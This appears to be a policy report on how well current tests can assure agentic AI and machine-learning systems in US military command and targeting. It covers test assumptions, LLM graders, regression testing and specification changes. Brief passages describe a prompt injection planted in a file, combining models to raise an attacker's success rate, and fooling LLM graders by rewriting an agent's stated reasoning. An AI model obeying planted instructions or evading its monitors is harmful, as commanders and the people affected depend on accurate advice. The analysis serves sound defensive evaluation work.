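In August 2026 Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and four colleagues published *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a study of how much confidence existing tests can give in agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They then examined which assumptions about the system under test each practice depends on. They identified eight, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

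| Group | Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and let a few cases stand for each | Actions that look alike can have very different consequences |
| | Testers know in advance what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources during the task |
| | The connected tools and databases are known before fielding and stay representative | New tools, agents or allied systems join later |
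| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference can lead to a different plan |
| | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| | The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | One agent's free-form text becomes another agent's input |
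| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | The agent works too quickly, or too obscurely, to follow |

The assumption about inputs matters for security as well as for test design. A language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction, so an enemy who plants "report this road as clear" in a file may change the agent's advice. Checking the file's format will not catch this, because the sentence is valid text. Experiments are also harder to interpret. If testers jam a radar and the agent turns to other sources, they cannot easily tell whether the jamming or the new sources changed the result.

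Memory causes a less obvious problem. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force and passes it from one watch to the next. Suppose that on Monday the agent infers that an unidentified contact is a fishing boat. On Tuesday a new officer sees "fishing boat" on the screen, with no indication that the label was inferred without anyone seeing the boat. The software has not changed, so no rule requires a new test.

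Changes of goal are hard to judge because a good change and a bad one can look identical. An agent may move fuel to the top of its list because new intelligence justifies it, or because it has misread the commander's order.

To illustrate problems with composability, the study describes separate agents that plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the supply plan might be based on the brigade reaching a river on Tuesday, and the strike plan on it arriving on Wednesday. The fault appears only when another agent combines the plans. Combining models can also create security failures. In a 2024 experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, although each complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

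Good supervision depends partly on having enough officers to check the agent's recommendations. If an officer needs ten minutes to check a recommendation properly, one officer can check 48 in an eight-hour shift. An agent that produces 500 per shift would need 11 officers. If there are only two, they will only glance at most recommendations, and the approval rate may well rise. It would also rise if the agent improved, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence that either the agent or the supervision is good.

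The study has limits. Classified programmes or testers' informal habits may already deal with some of these problems without public documents showing it. Richard and colleagues chose their interviewees through personal contacts, ran no experiments, and inferred the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work. Inference is enough to assess some of the assumptions. For example, an agent that acts on its memory can obviously change without a new version number. But only trials can show how often two staffs would get seriously different plans from the same agent.

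### Two reassignments in one test class

The study's clearest example is an agent that tracks all the units in a theatre of war and recommends new tasks for them. It proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other, an hour before the main attack, reassigns the unit that is screening the attackers by watching for the enemy and shielding them. This leaves the main force without a screen when it is most vulnerable.

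Software testers normally divide a system's behaviour into equivalence classes, groups of cases they expect it to handle in the same way, and test a few cases from each. Both of these moves are unit reassignments that use the same database and fill in the same fields, so a tester could easily put them in one class, test only the one involving the maintenance unit, and record the class as passed.

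More trials would help less than one might expect. Suppose (with invented figures) that one reassignment in 200 removes a vital screen. A random sample of 59 recommendations, all of them sound, would demonstrate a 95 per cent success rate, but 74 per cent of random samples of that size would include no reassignment that removes a vital screen.

The testers couldn't rely on a separate class for units that protect others, because moving a screening unit does no harm a week before the attack, when another unit has taken over, or after the commander has cancelled the operation. The right class depends on the current plan, which keeps changing. Listing every possible move isn't practical either. If each of 40 units could go to any of 30 new tasks, there are 1,200 single moves and about 700,000 pairs of moves. Two moves can be harmless separately and disastrous together, for instance if each unit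 is the other's reserve.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers need clearly defined limits on the agent's authority. One such limit might read, "The agent shall not recommend moving a protective unit within 12 hours of the operation it protects, unless it names a replacement and marks the recommendation for the commander's attention." Testers can check this limit without listing every move the agent might recommend. The check still relies on the records. If an officer gave the screening order by radio and nobody entered it in the database, the agent could break the rule without anyone noticing.

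### An assurance case built from narrow claims

An assurance case has three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable, and the evidence is what testers have observed. The argument, which people tend to neglect, is the reasoning for why that evidence supports a claim about the system in use.

Suppose the claim is that the agent gives sound advice on reassigning units, and the evidence is an exercise in which officers approved of 97 out of 100 recommendations. The evidence supports the claim only if the agent in the field is similar enough to the agent in the exercise. Three months later, the agent has a different memory, access to two more databases and a different kind of operation to support. The 97 per cent figure is still accurate for the exercise, but the commander can no longer infer much from it. Richard and colleagues think assurance of agents usually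 fails at this step, because a programme can complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

They propose replacing the broad claim with ten narrower ones that testers can support. Four of their main ideas might look like this for the reassignment agent.

| Narrow claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent advises only on maintenance and supply units, in one theatre | Scenarios sampled from that declared role | The enemy creates a situation outside it |
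| It reads the current plan before each recommendation and uses approved sources | Logs of every step | It follows the right steps but reasons badly |
| Separate software blocks any forbidden move before it takes effect | Proofs or tests of that software | The unit records are wrong |
| Repeated runs of the same task give sound advice at least 95 per cent of the time | Many runs from the same starting memory | The memory in the field is different |

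Like the run-time monitors described earlier, the blocking software compares a proposed action with a written rule, so it does not need to assess whether the agent's whole plan is wise. Checks on the logs can also be exact. A rule such as "no message leaves before an officer approves it" applies to the order of events, so the wording of the message does not affect the result.

Testers need to run each task many times to measure how much an agent's results vary. Suppose two agents each attempt 20 tasks, ten times each, and both succeed in 180 of the 200 runs. Agent A succeeds every time on 18 tasks and fails every time on the other two, while Agent B succeeds nine times out of ten on every task. The brigade can give A the 18 tasks it does well, but it has to check everything B does. B would complete all 20 tasks in a row only 12 per cent of the time. A tester who ran each task once would probably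 not see the difference between the two agents.

Variation between runs can also hide whether a change made any difference. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than this variation.

The remaining claims cover matters such as tracing a change in behaviour to its cause, correcting a false memory everywhere it has spread, and following an error from one agent to the next. Many of the proposed methods are still at an early stage, and no one has validated them for military command. Where testers can't produce evidence, the study recommends that a named person take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and that the approval expire under stated conditions.

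This seems a sensible way to avoid claiming too much, but the commander wants to know whether the advice is good, and none of the four claims in the table fully establishes that. An agent restricted to maintenance and supply may also be much less useful than the one the army wanted to buy. And although military officials often cite human supervision as the main safeguard, the study leaves the question of how to establish that supervision works to research on human operators.

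### Using one model to grade another

Reading an agent's logs takes a long time, so testers may give them to a second language model with written marking rules. Graders that gather their own evidence have come close to human reviewers on software tasks, but Richard and colleagues list several weaknesses:

- In a 2025 comparison with expert judgments of agents' trajectories, no grader did well on every type of task. Newer models may do better, but a tester would have to check.
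- Rewording the marking rules, without changing their meaning, can change the verdict.
- Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent in a 2026 study. An enemy who could influence the agent's text might exploit this.

A grader built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots.

Richard and colleagues consider graders better suited to exploring results and choosing what to examine than to certifying a system. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 runs go wrong. The grader catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good runs, so it flags 18 bad runs and 49 good ones. Human reviewers can then find most of the faults by reading 67 logs instead of 1,000. But treating the share of flagged runs as the failure rate would give 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate of 2 per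 cent. A more lenient grader would make the agent look better than it is. People therefore need to mark a random sample of runs themselves, including runs that the grader passed.

### The 30-day target and the request for a common test system

In the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this target is to be a main criterion when the department buys models. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with security approvals, contracting and hiring. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In remarks reported by Lopez, he said such barriers now count as operational risks.

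The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but much of the department's detailed advice on testing AI is in manuals and guidebooks, which are not laws.

Thirty days is long enough for some kinds of test. Running 200 five-minute tasks ten times each takes about a week on one computer and less on several. An exercise with real staffs and an opposing force could easily take more than a month to arrange. The target is therefore much more realistic if the tasks, marking rules and software are ready before a new model comes out.

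The department started looking for such a system in March 2026, two months after setting the target. Under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT, its Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave companies 13 days to respond to a request for an "evaluation harness", software that can connect to any supplier's model and test it consistently. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the government also wanted its own benchmarks, designed to resist gaming. The harness should simulate poor or broken network connections and launch automated attacks on the model.

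ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the government wants the harness to test agents as well as single answers. The government also wants to know whether people and AI together achieve better mission outcomes than either alone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, called for standardised test methods across the national security agencies, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

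### Agent Network

The Department of War launched Agent Network, one of the seven priority projects in its AI strategy, on 25 June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Three regional commands are taking part, and the technology builds on work by Palantir and Lumbra. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

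Even when a commander makes the final choice, agents can influence it by choosing what the commander sees. If they find 40 possible targets and present three, they have already removed 37, perhaps including the best one. Testers would have to examine the three options, the rejected candidates and the sources that the agents did not consult.

The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development, but its announcement included no pass marks or results. An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge.

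Public evaluations of military language models are scarce. CSIS has tested whether models tend towards escalation or cooperation in international crises, which is useful but very different from testing targeting advice. In the latest public comparison for Maven, from 2024, the system identified 60 per cent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 per cent. That result cannot be used to judge the present system because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, Maven has mainly used computer vision and added frontier language models only recently.

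### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that the United States is in a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If security approval takes 12 to 18 months and companies release new models every few months, staff will always be using old ones. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the United States could overtake China by learning faster and replacing what does not work. Supporters of speed can also point to the war with Iran. The department's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that Maven and a data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks.

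The number of strikes measures speed, though, not how many targets were correct. FPRI's argument also depends on finding out quickly what doesn't work. Under the January strategy, the department will base funding decisions mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Usage is easy to count, but a busy staff may rely heavily on a convenient model that is often wrong.

The most detailed criticism comes from Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go. Their complaint is that the department has removed checks without building the means to evaluate what it fields:

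- It relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models.
- It increased the number of suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026 without a matching increase in testers.
- The office responsible for AI assurance lost staff this year, after the earlier cuts at the operational testing office.
- NSPM-11 did not assign assurance to any office or provide money for it.
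- The department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the priority projects.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hasty testing can slow adoption, because soldiers stop using systems they don't trust. They would grant provisional security approval quickly but keep a separate, independent test of whether each model can do its job. The test would compare each version of a model with human analysts on classified data. This addresses much of the case for speed, since the longest delay they describe is in security approval.

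Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite error rates from a 2025 benchmark, which can't be used to judge the models released since. The missed deadline doesn't show that an untested model has done harm, and they don't identify a strike that went wrong because of a language model. However, they point out that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct, and without that record such an error would be hard to find.

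Human review is the main protection in the meantime. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's model, through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Checking each target for ten minutes would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage. Maven's managers say it has since reached 5,000 targets in a day, which would take more than 100 people to check. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Kane and Chaudhry want experiments that measure how carefully operators check recommendations at the pace of real operations.

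Congress has already ordered some of the missing capacity. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a protected environment for trying out AI, a cross-department assessment team and a committee to oversee AI. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that these requirements are binding, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them. Yet Kane and Chaudhry report that the department had set up none of the three by August 2026, although all the deadlines had passed. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

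## When test results stop applying to a fielded system

Suppose the drone passes its operational test in June and the brigade takes it to the front in July. By November the company has sent two updates and the enemy has new camouflage nets. The artillery has also begun firing on the drone's alerts without waiting for an observer to confirm them. Because of these changes, the commander can no longer assume that the June test results apply to the drone.

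### When the system changes

Retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere in its operating envelope, even if the company meant to fix only one fault. Detecting a change to the system is fairly easy. Engineers can calculate a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone alters even one number in the model, and compare it with the hash in the test report. They need similar records for the camera's software, the image compression and the cut-off for alerts. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) points out that a change in a sensor can alter the quality of the data that reaches the model. (An agent's memory can also change its behaviour without any update.)

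How much to retest depends on which part changed. If a system gets a new radio, testers need to repeat the tests of the link and its delays, but the model's detection rate still applies. A new camera requires new test flights, because images from the old camera cannot show how well the model works with images from the new one.

### When the world changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Sometimes only the mix of conditions shifts, as when more trucks are hidden under trees, and testers can reweight the results they already have. They have no results to reweight for a new type of camouflage net, so they have to fly trials against captured or copied nets, including some in haze and low sun.

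The shift is harder to notice than an update. Software can warn the operator when images look unlike the training data, and the Defense Science Board recommends such warnings for systems that have to learn quickly. But fresh snow might set off the warning without affecting detection, and a very good net might not set it off, because it makes a truck look like an ordinary bush. The number of alerts is also ambiguous, since a fall from 40 a day to 25 could mean that the nets work or that the enemy sent fewer trucks.

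The drone's log records its alerts but not its misses, so the brigade needs another source, such as scouts, to learn where the trucks were. Suppose scouts confirm 20 trucks a week, and every three weeks the brigade checks how many of those 60 trucks the drone missed, investigating if it missed 11 or more. If the drone still finds 90 per cent of trucks, about 3 per cent of checks would lead to a needless investigation. If it now finds only 80 per cent, each check would have just a 68 per cent chance of prompting an investigation.

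### When the use changes

In an area where one vehicle in a hundred is military, about one in ten alerts from a drone that just meets its specification will be for a civilian vehicle. An observer checking the alerts loses a few minutes to each false one, but if the guns fire on every alert, about one fire mission in ten will be aimed at civilians.

The measured detection rate still applies because neither the model nor the roads have changed. But the brigade needs a new operational test that covers everything from the alert to the first shell and sets a much stricter limit on false alarms. Software can flag flights at the wrong height or hour, but it can't detect what people do with an alert, so somebody has to compare the brigade's orders with the concept of employment, the plan for who will use the drone, how, and for what purpose.

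### Retesting an updated model

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything has become worse. For the drone, testers keep a fixed set of recordings of 1,000 military trucks and several thousand civilian vehicles. They run the old version first. If it doesn't reproduce its earlier score, something in the test equipment has changed and they need to find out what. Then they run the new version and check that its false-positive rate hasn't risen, since lowering the cut-off would find more trucks without improving the model.

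In this invented example, the company has retrained the model to find more trucks at the edge of woodland.

| Condition | Trucks | Old version found | New version found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 500 | 480 (96%) | 492 (98.4%) |
| Woodland edge | 250 | 215 (86%) | 235 (94%) |
| Haze | 150 | 129 (86%) | 105 (70%) |
| Camouflage nets | 100 | 80 (80%) | 90 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 904 (90.4%) | 922 (92.2%) |

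Average recall has risen by almost two percentage points, but recall in haze has fallen by 16 points and is now below the specification's minimum of 75 per cent. A company that reported only the average could truthfully call this an improvement. The average assumes that haze affects 15 per cent of trucks. If haze affects more than about 24 per cent, the new version has lower average recall than the old one. If it affects half, average recall is 83 per cent with the new version and 89 per cent with the old.

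Testing both versions on the same recordings also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the new version misses 30 trucks in haze that the old one found, and finds 6 that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one version as the other, and a split as uneven as 30 to 6 would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

Checking many conditions produces some false alarms. With 20 conditions and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to get worse even if the update did nothing. Testers should therefore repeat the test on new recordings when a condition appears to get worse, unless the fall is as clear as the one in haze.

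A fixed test set becomes outdated, and a company that repeatedly sees its scores on the set may end up tuning the model to it. The testers therefore also need to run both versions on fresh footage. Suppose the old version scores 90 per cent on the fixed set and 81 per cent on footage from the past month. The model is the same in both tests, so the fall must come from the footage, perhaps because of the new nets. If the new version scores 88 per cent on the same recent footage, the update has recovered most of the loss. A tester who ran only the new version would see a fall from 92 per cent on the fixed set to 88 per cent on the recent footage, and might blame the update.

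The testers should write the rule for rejecting an update before they see any results. One version might read:

"Reject the update if recall falls below its minimum in any listed condition, if recall falls by more than five points in any condition after a repeat test, or if the false-positive rate exceeds its limit. Install an accepted update on two drones first. Return to the previous version if either drone misses 11 of its first 60 confirmed trucks."

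This rule would reject the update in the table. It also requires the brigade to keep a complete copy of the old version, with matching settings. Rolling back won't necessarily help if the enemy has changed its nets, since the old model may perform just as badly against them. The brigade could keep both versions and use the old one in haze, but then somebody would have to test the switch between them.

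### The rule for autonomous weapons

If the army arms the drone, it will have to follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023). The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing before fielding, to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt. After the initial operational test, any change to the system requires further verification and testing, including a regression test of the software, automated where feasible, to check that critical safety features have not got worse. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that this requirement covers changes that result from machine learning.

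An autonomous weapon that senior officials have already approved may need a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

The directive therefore recognises all three kinds of change, but it leaves much unsettled. Its regression test covers safety features, so a drone that finds fewer trucks in haze might still pass. The directive doesn't quantify "substantially", and a review can start only after somebody has noticed the difference. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing, issued partly under the directive's authority, supplies some of the missing procedure.

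The current text took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing the original of November 2012. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there was no public report of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force.

### Gaps in the rules for buying software

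The department buys most custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules from 2020 meant to deliver software in short cycles. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how well the pathway and its guidance prepare a programme for a model that changes. Lugo and Davis took a hypothetical targeting programme that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to an operator, and traced it through the planning documents the rules require. For comparison, they did the same with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

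Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. They rated it partial on data, lifecycle management, human oversight, and cybersecurity and traceability. They rated it explicit on testing, but only because they counted the supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, which a programme office might overlook.

The partial ratings conceal some serious omissions:

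- The planning documents don't have to say where training data came from, how good the labels must be or how to number versions of a dataset. A programme could own its data and still be unable to retrain its model.
- No document clearly requires a record linking each release to its data, training settings, model and software. After a bad recommendation, engineers might be unable to tell poisoned data from a software attack, or to return confidently to a version that worked.
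- A government-wide memorandum supports monitoring after purchase, rollback and performance standards for new versions. But the guidance sets no baseline for detecting drift and no threshold for retraining.

Lugo and Davis worry that programme offices will treat a retrained model as an ordinary software update. Offices may be tempted to do so because maintaining a system like the flight planner mainly involves making sure that weather and airspace data keep arriving in the right format. That check is not enough for the drone, because correctly formatted images can still show a net that the model has never seen.

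They propose a separate route for AI within the pathway, with a support plan that states what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and fresh approval. This would be useful even if the thresholds differed between programmes, because each office would at least have to set them.

The study covers only planning, for an imaginary programme, and one author made all the ratings. It shows what the documents leave out, but a capable office may already write its own triggers. An office may also neglect guidance that does exist. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials told congressional auditors that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

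### The case for testing after purchase

Formal testing often ends with the operational tests that support full production, just as ordinary units begin to learn what a system can do. The Defense Science Board's 2024 report argues that the Defense Department discards much of this knowledge. It recommends that the services collect data and users' comments from training and operations, and store the data where developers and researchers can use them to improve the system.

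The board also wants programme executives to fund teams that track new threats. If an enemy develops something the programme did not plan for, officials should either formally accept the risk or plan an upgrade. For the drone, such a team might obtain one of the new nets before most of the enemy's trucks had them.

The faster a system is updated, the less closely people can supervise this testing. The board thinks testers can check each new version of a vehicle detector themselves, because it changes slowly. If an opponent forces changes within days or hours, automatic tests have to run most of the checks while testers review the overall results. A jammer that adapts during a battle changes too quickly for either approach, so testers have to check beforehand the guardrails that limit what it can take in and do.

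The existing system of milestones slows the delivery of new software functions. The board's report describes software for Air Force operations centres whose developers had built testing into their work and could have delivered new functions much faster than the formal reviews allowed. At the time of the report, no weapon programme was using the Software Acquisition Pathway.

The board makes a strong case for what the department could learn, but it draws heavily on commercial practice. A company whose products send back data over a reliable network can collect it more easily than a brigade under jamming. Field data also can't fully replace tests, because nobody controls the conditions and tired soldiers may report only the failures that annoyed them. The brigade could use field data to decide what to test next, then measure it under controlled conditions.

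### Expiry dates and who would own them

An expiry date on test evidence would force somebody to decide whether it still applies. A date alone is a crude measure, because an update may arrive the day after the test, while a drone on a quiet border may stay the same for years. It would be better to make the evidence expire on stated events, with a date as a backstop:

"This evidence expires after 12 months, or sooner if the model, camera or alert cut-off changes, a unit uses the drone outside its listed missions, or the drone misses 11 or more of 60 confirmed trucks."

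It is hard to decide who should keep the record, because no single office has all the necessary information. The programme office knows which version is flying, intelligence staff hear about new nets, and the commander decides how to use the alerts. The programme office could keep the record and pay for retests, but it has an interest in finding that its own evidence is still valid. An independent tester would be a better judge of that, but the operational testing offices may not have enough staff after the 2025 cuts.

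The rule also has to cover evidence that lapses in the middle of a battle. Commanders would probably ignore an order to ground the drone, and they might be right to. A more realistic rule would restrict the drone's use, for example by requiring an observer to confirm every alert until the retest. The commander could override even that restriction, in writing and for a few days.

### What continuous testing costs a combat unit

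In the earlier example, checking the drone's minimum in each of four conditions took 240 trials. If testers can present ten trucks per flight hour, the trials take 24 flight hours. A brigade that flies its drones for 200 hours a month and receives a new model every month would use 12 per cent of its flight hours on tests, and would also need trucks and drivers.

Monitoring takes analyst time and transmission time even when nobody is testing an update. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to match each of the 20 trucks the scouts report each week with the drone's log, the work takes five hours a week. An hour of video recorded at five megabits per second takes five hours to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, and a transmitter that stays on that long may draw artillery fire.

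Much of this work can move away from the front. A laboratory can run the fixed set without involving the brigade, and a test unit at home can fly the 240 trials. The brigade would still have to supply fresh footage, but it could send short clips on a memory card with the supply trucks. Testing updates every three months instead of every month would cut the flying by two-thirds, although soldiers would wait longer for improvements.

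A commander whose drones can't detect trucks under the new nets will want an update that day. The laboratory could run the update on the fixed test set overnight, and the brigade could install it on two drones in the morning. An observer would confirm every alert until the test unit had flown the full trials.

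## Whether specifications should change during development and use

By November the drone could pass every test in its specification and still miss trucks under the enemy's new camouflage nets, because the test recordings show only the old nets. The programme office could add recordings of the new nets to the tests, lower the detection threshold, or give the drone a different job. Each would change the specification, but few people would object to new recordings, while many would object to a lower threshold.

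### Four levels of change

| What changes | Current entry for the drone | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Alert observers to enemy trucks, so that they can check each one and call in the guns | The guns fire on alerts without waiting for an observer |
| Mission-level measure | Share of enemy trucks that the brigade stops in three days | Trucks delayed by a day also count |
| Technical parameter | Average recall of at least 90 per cent | Average recall of at least 85 per cent |
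| Test set | Recordings of 1,000 military trucks and several thousand civilian vehicles | Recordings of the new nets |

Much of the disagreement about revision arises because people mean different levels of specification. Those who want faster change usually object to technical parameters that are no longer justified, while their critics usually fear that a programme will abandon its mission without saying so. A buyer can address both concerns by keeping the purpose and the mission-level measure steady for years while engineers change technical details, such as the radio, every month. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems leans towards this approach. It expects technical specifications to change repeatedly during development while the system still meets its key performance parameters, and acknowledges that this is hard to manage.

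Some disagreement remains, because a change at one level can affect another. In the regression test described earlier, the updated model found 92.2 per cent of trucks. Removing the 150 haze recordings from the test set would raise the same model's score to 96.1 per cent. The threshold would still be 90 per cent, but it would be much easier to reach.

### The case for revising

The simplest argument for revision is that testing uncovers needs nobody foresaw. The drone's specification had no rule for old alerts, and the need for one became clear only under jamming. Refusing to add the rule would hold the company to a document known to be wrong. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon usually fixes cost, schedule and performance at the start, while leading companies reassess users' needs and the product's definition at least every six months. GAO adds that a weapon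 that meets all its technical parameters is not useful if soldiers' needs have changed.

GAO cites the Army's augmented-reality headset, IVAS, as an example. The Army still has no usable version after three attempts since 2018, and nearly 10,000 headsets that fell short of soldiers' needs are going into storage. GAO blames the overall approach to running programmes, including optimistic plans and early spending, so the headsets are better evidence for learning early than for revising specifications.

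The best reply is that careful engineering would have found many of these needs before anyone signed a contract. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2016) examined nine programmes. The first version of the Small Diameter Bomb had mature technology and detailed engineering before development began, and it stayed within its cost and schedule estimates. The F-35 fighter began with a highly complex design, immature technology and little systems engineering, and ran into serious trouble. Nine selected cases can't establish a general rule, but doing the engineering early is sensible and would make many revisions unnecessary. It helps less with a learned model, whose failures are hard to predict from the design.

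Opponents also adapt. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reports that a new battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted about seven months before being replaced in 2022, but only four to six weeks by early 2025. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia has repeatedly reconfigured the parts of an attack drone originally designed in Iran, with factories running competing design programmes in parallel.

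A critic could answer that a good specification would survive such changes, and this is a good reason to write requirements as results. A specification that names a radio frequency is out of date as soon as the enemy jams that frequency. If it instead requires the link to work for 95 per cent of a flight "under the jamming found at the front", the company can change frequencies without asking anyone. But testers still have to reproduce that jamming, and last year's recording of it will be wrong. The test set therefore needs revising instead of the technical parameter, but revising a test set is cheaper and causes fewer arguments.

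Finally, early requirements are partly guesses about what the technology can do. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes had started on a rapid route with technology that needed more time to develop. With AI, the guess may also be too low. If models improve so much that 98 per cent recall becomes easy, a company contracted to deliver 90 per cent has little reason to exceed that.

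The buyer could avoid the guess by waiting for a working prototype before setting any threshold. That works well for a small drone, which a company can build with its own money, but it is harder for a warship. Even for the drone, waiting settles only the first version's threshold, and the brigade will want later versions.

### The case against revising

The most serious objection is that officials will lower a threshold to fit what the company has built. In early 2013, for example, FlightGlobal reported that the F-35 programme was relaxing specifications for all three versions of the aircraft because of test results. The figures below show sustained turns in multiples of the force of gravity and the time needed to accelerate from Mach 0.8 to Mach 1.2.

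| Version | Old turn requirement | New turn requirement | Extra time allowed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A (Air Force) | 5.3 g | 4.6 g | 8 seconds |
| F-35B (Marine Corps) | 5.0 g | 4.5 g | 16 seconds |
| F-35C (Navy) | 5.1 g | 5.0 g | At least 43 seconds |

At the same speed, an aircraft that turns at 4.6 g instead of 5.3 g needs a circle about 16 per cent wider. An experienced officer told FlightGlobal that the changes would have "a big tactical impact".

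Lowering a threshold can still be right. The original figure may have been a guess, and a shortfall of a tenth of a g would not justify scrapping a fighter. An aircraft that usually fires from long range may not need its tightest turn, but that has to be argued from its missions, because test results show only what the aircraft does, not what its pilots need. If the test result is the programme's only reason for lowering the threshold, the programme has stopped using the specification to judge the aircraft.

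Revision also makes results harder to compare. If the drone scores 92 per cent this year and 89 per cent next year, after testers have added the new nets, the drone may have got worse or the test may have got harder. A regression test on both sets of recordings would show which, if the testers have kept the old model and recordings.

Contracts make changing a specification more difficult. Suppose a company lost the competition because its drone found only 86 per cent of trucks. If the programme office lowers the threshold to 85 per cent a year later, that company has good reason to complain. The winner may also have reason to complain if the threshold rises after it has set its price. Lawyers face a similar problem, since they may have approved the armed drone on the understanding that an operator would check every target.

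A contract can deal with part of this by setting out how changes will be made and priced, and bidders can compete on the price of later changes. A legal review can list the facts its approval depends on, so that everyone knows which changes will reopen the review. These arrangements don't help much when a change is so large that the buyer would have run a different competition, and the honest course then is a new contract.

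One objection to changing specifications during development is cost. GAO found in 2008 that 63 per cent of the programmes it reviewed had changed their requirements after development began. Their costs had risen by 72 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for programmes that did not change them, according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2008).

These figures don't establish that the changes caused the extra cost. A programme that has overspent may cut its requirements to save money, in which case the cost growth came first. Poor preparation could also cause both the changes and the cost growth. GAO reported in 2016 that cost growth is often related more directly to weak systems engineering than to "requirements creep", the gradual addition of new demands.

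How much work a change takes also depends on how much the company has already built. The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six Constellation-class frigates before their basic and functional design was complete, and in November 2025 it announced it was ending work on four of them. Changing a ship under construction means cutting steel, while adding nets to the drone's test set takes a few days of flying. A rule on changes that is strict enough for the frigate would be far too slow for the test recordings.

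### Passing by repetition or by a lower threshold

Two simple calculations show how revision can make a poor system look acceptable. A drone with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent passes the earlier zero-failure test of 29 trucks 4.7 per cent of the time. If the programme allows five attempts, each with 29 new trucks, the chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.047)^5 = 0.21.

The drone now has a 21 per cent chance of passing, so a test meant to give 95 per cent confidence gives about 79 per cent.

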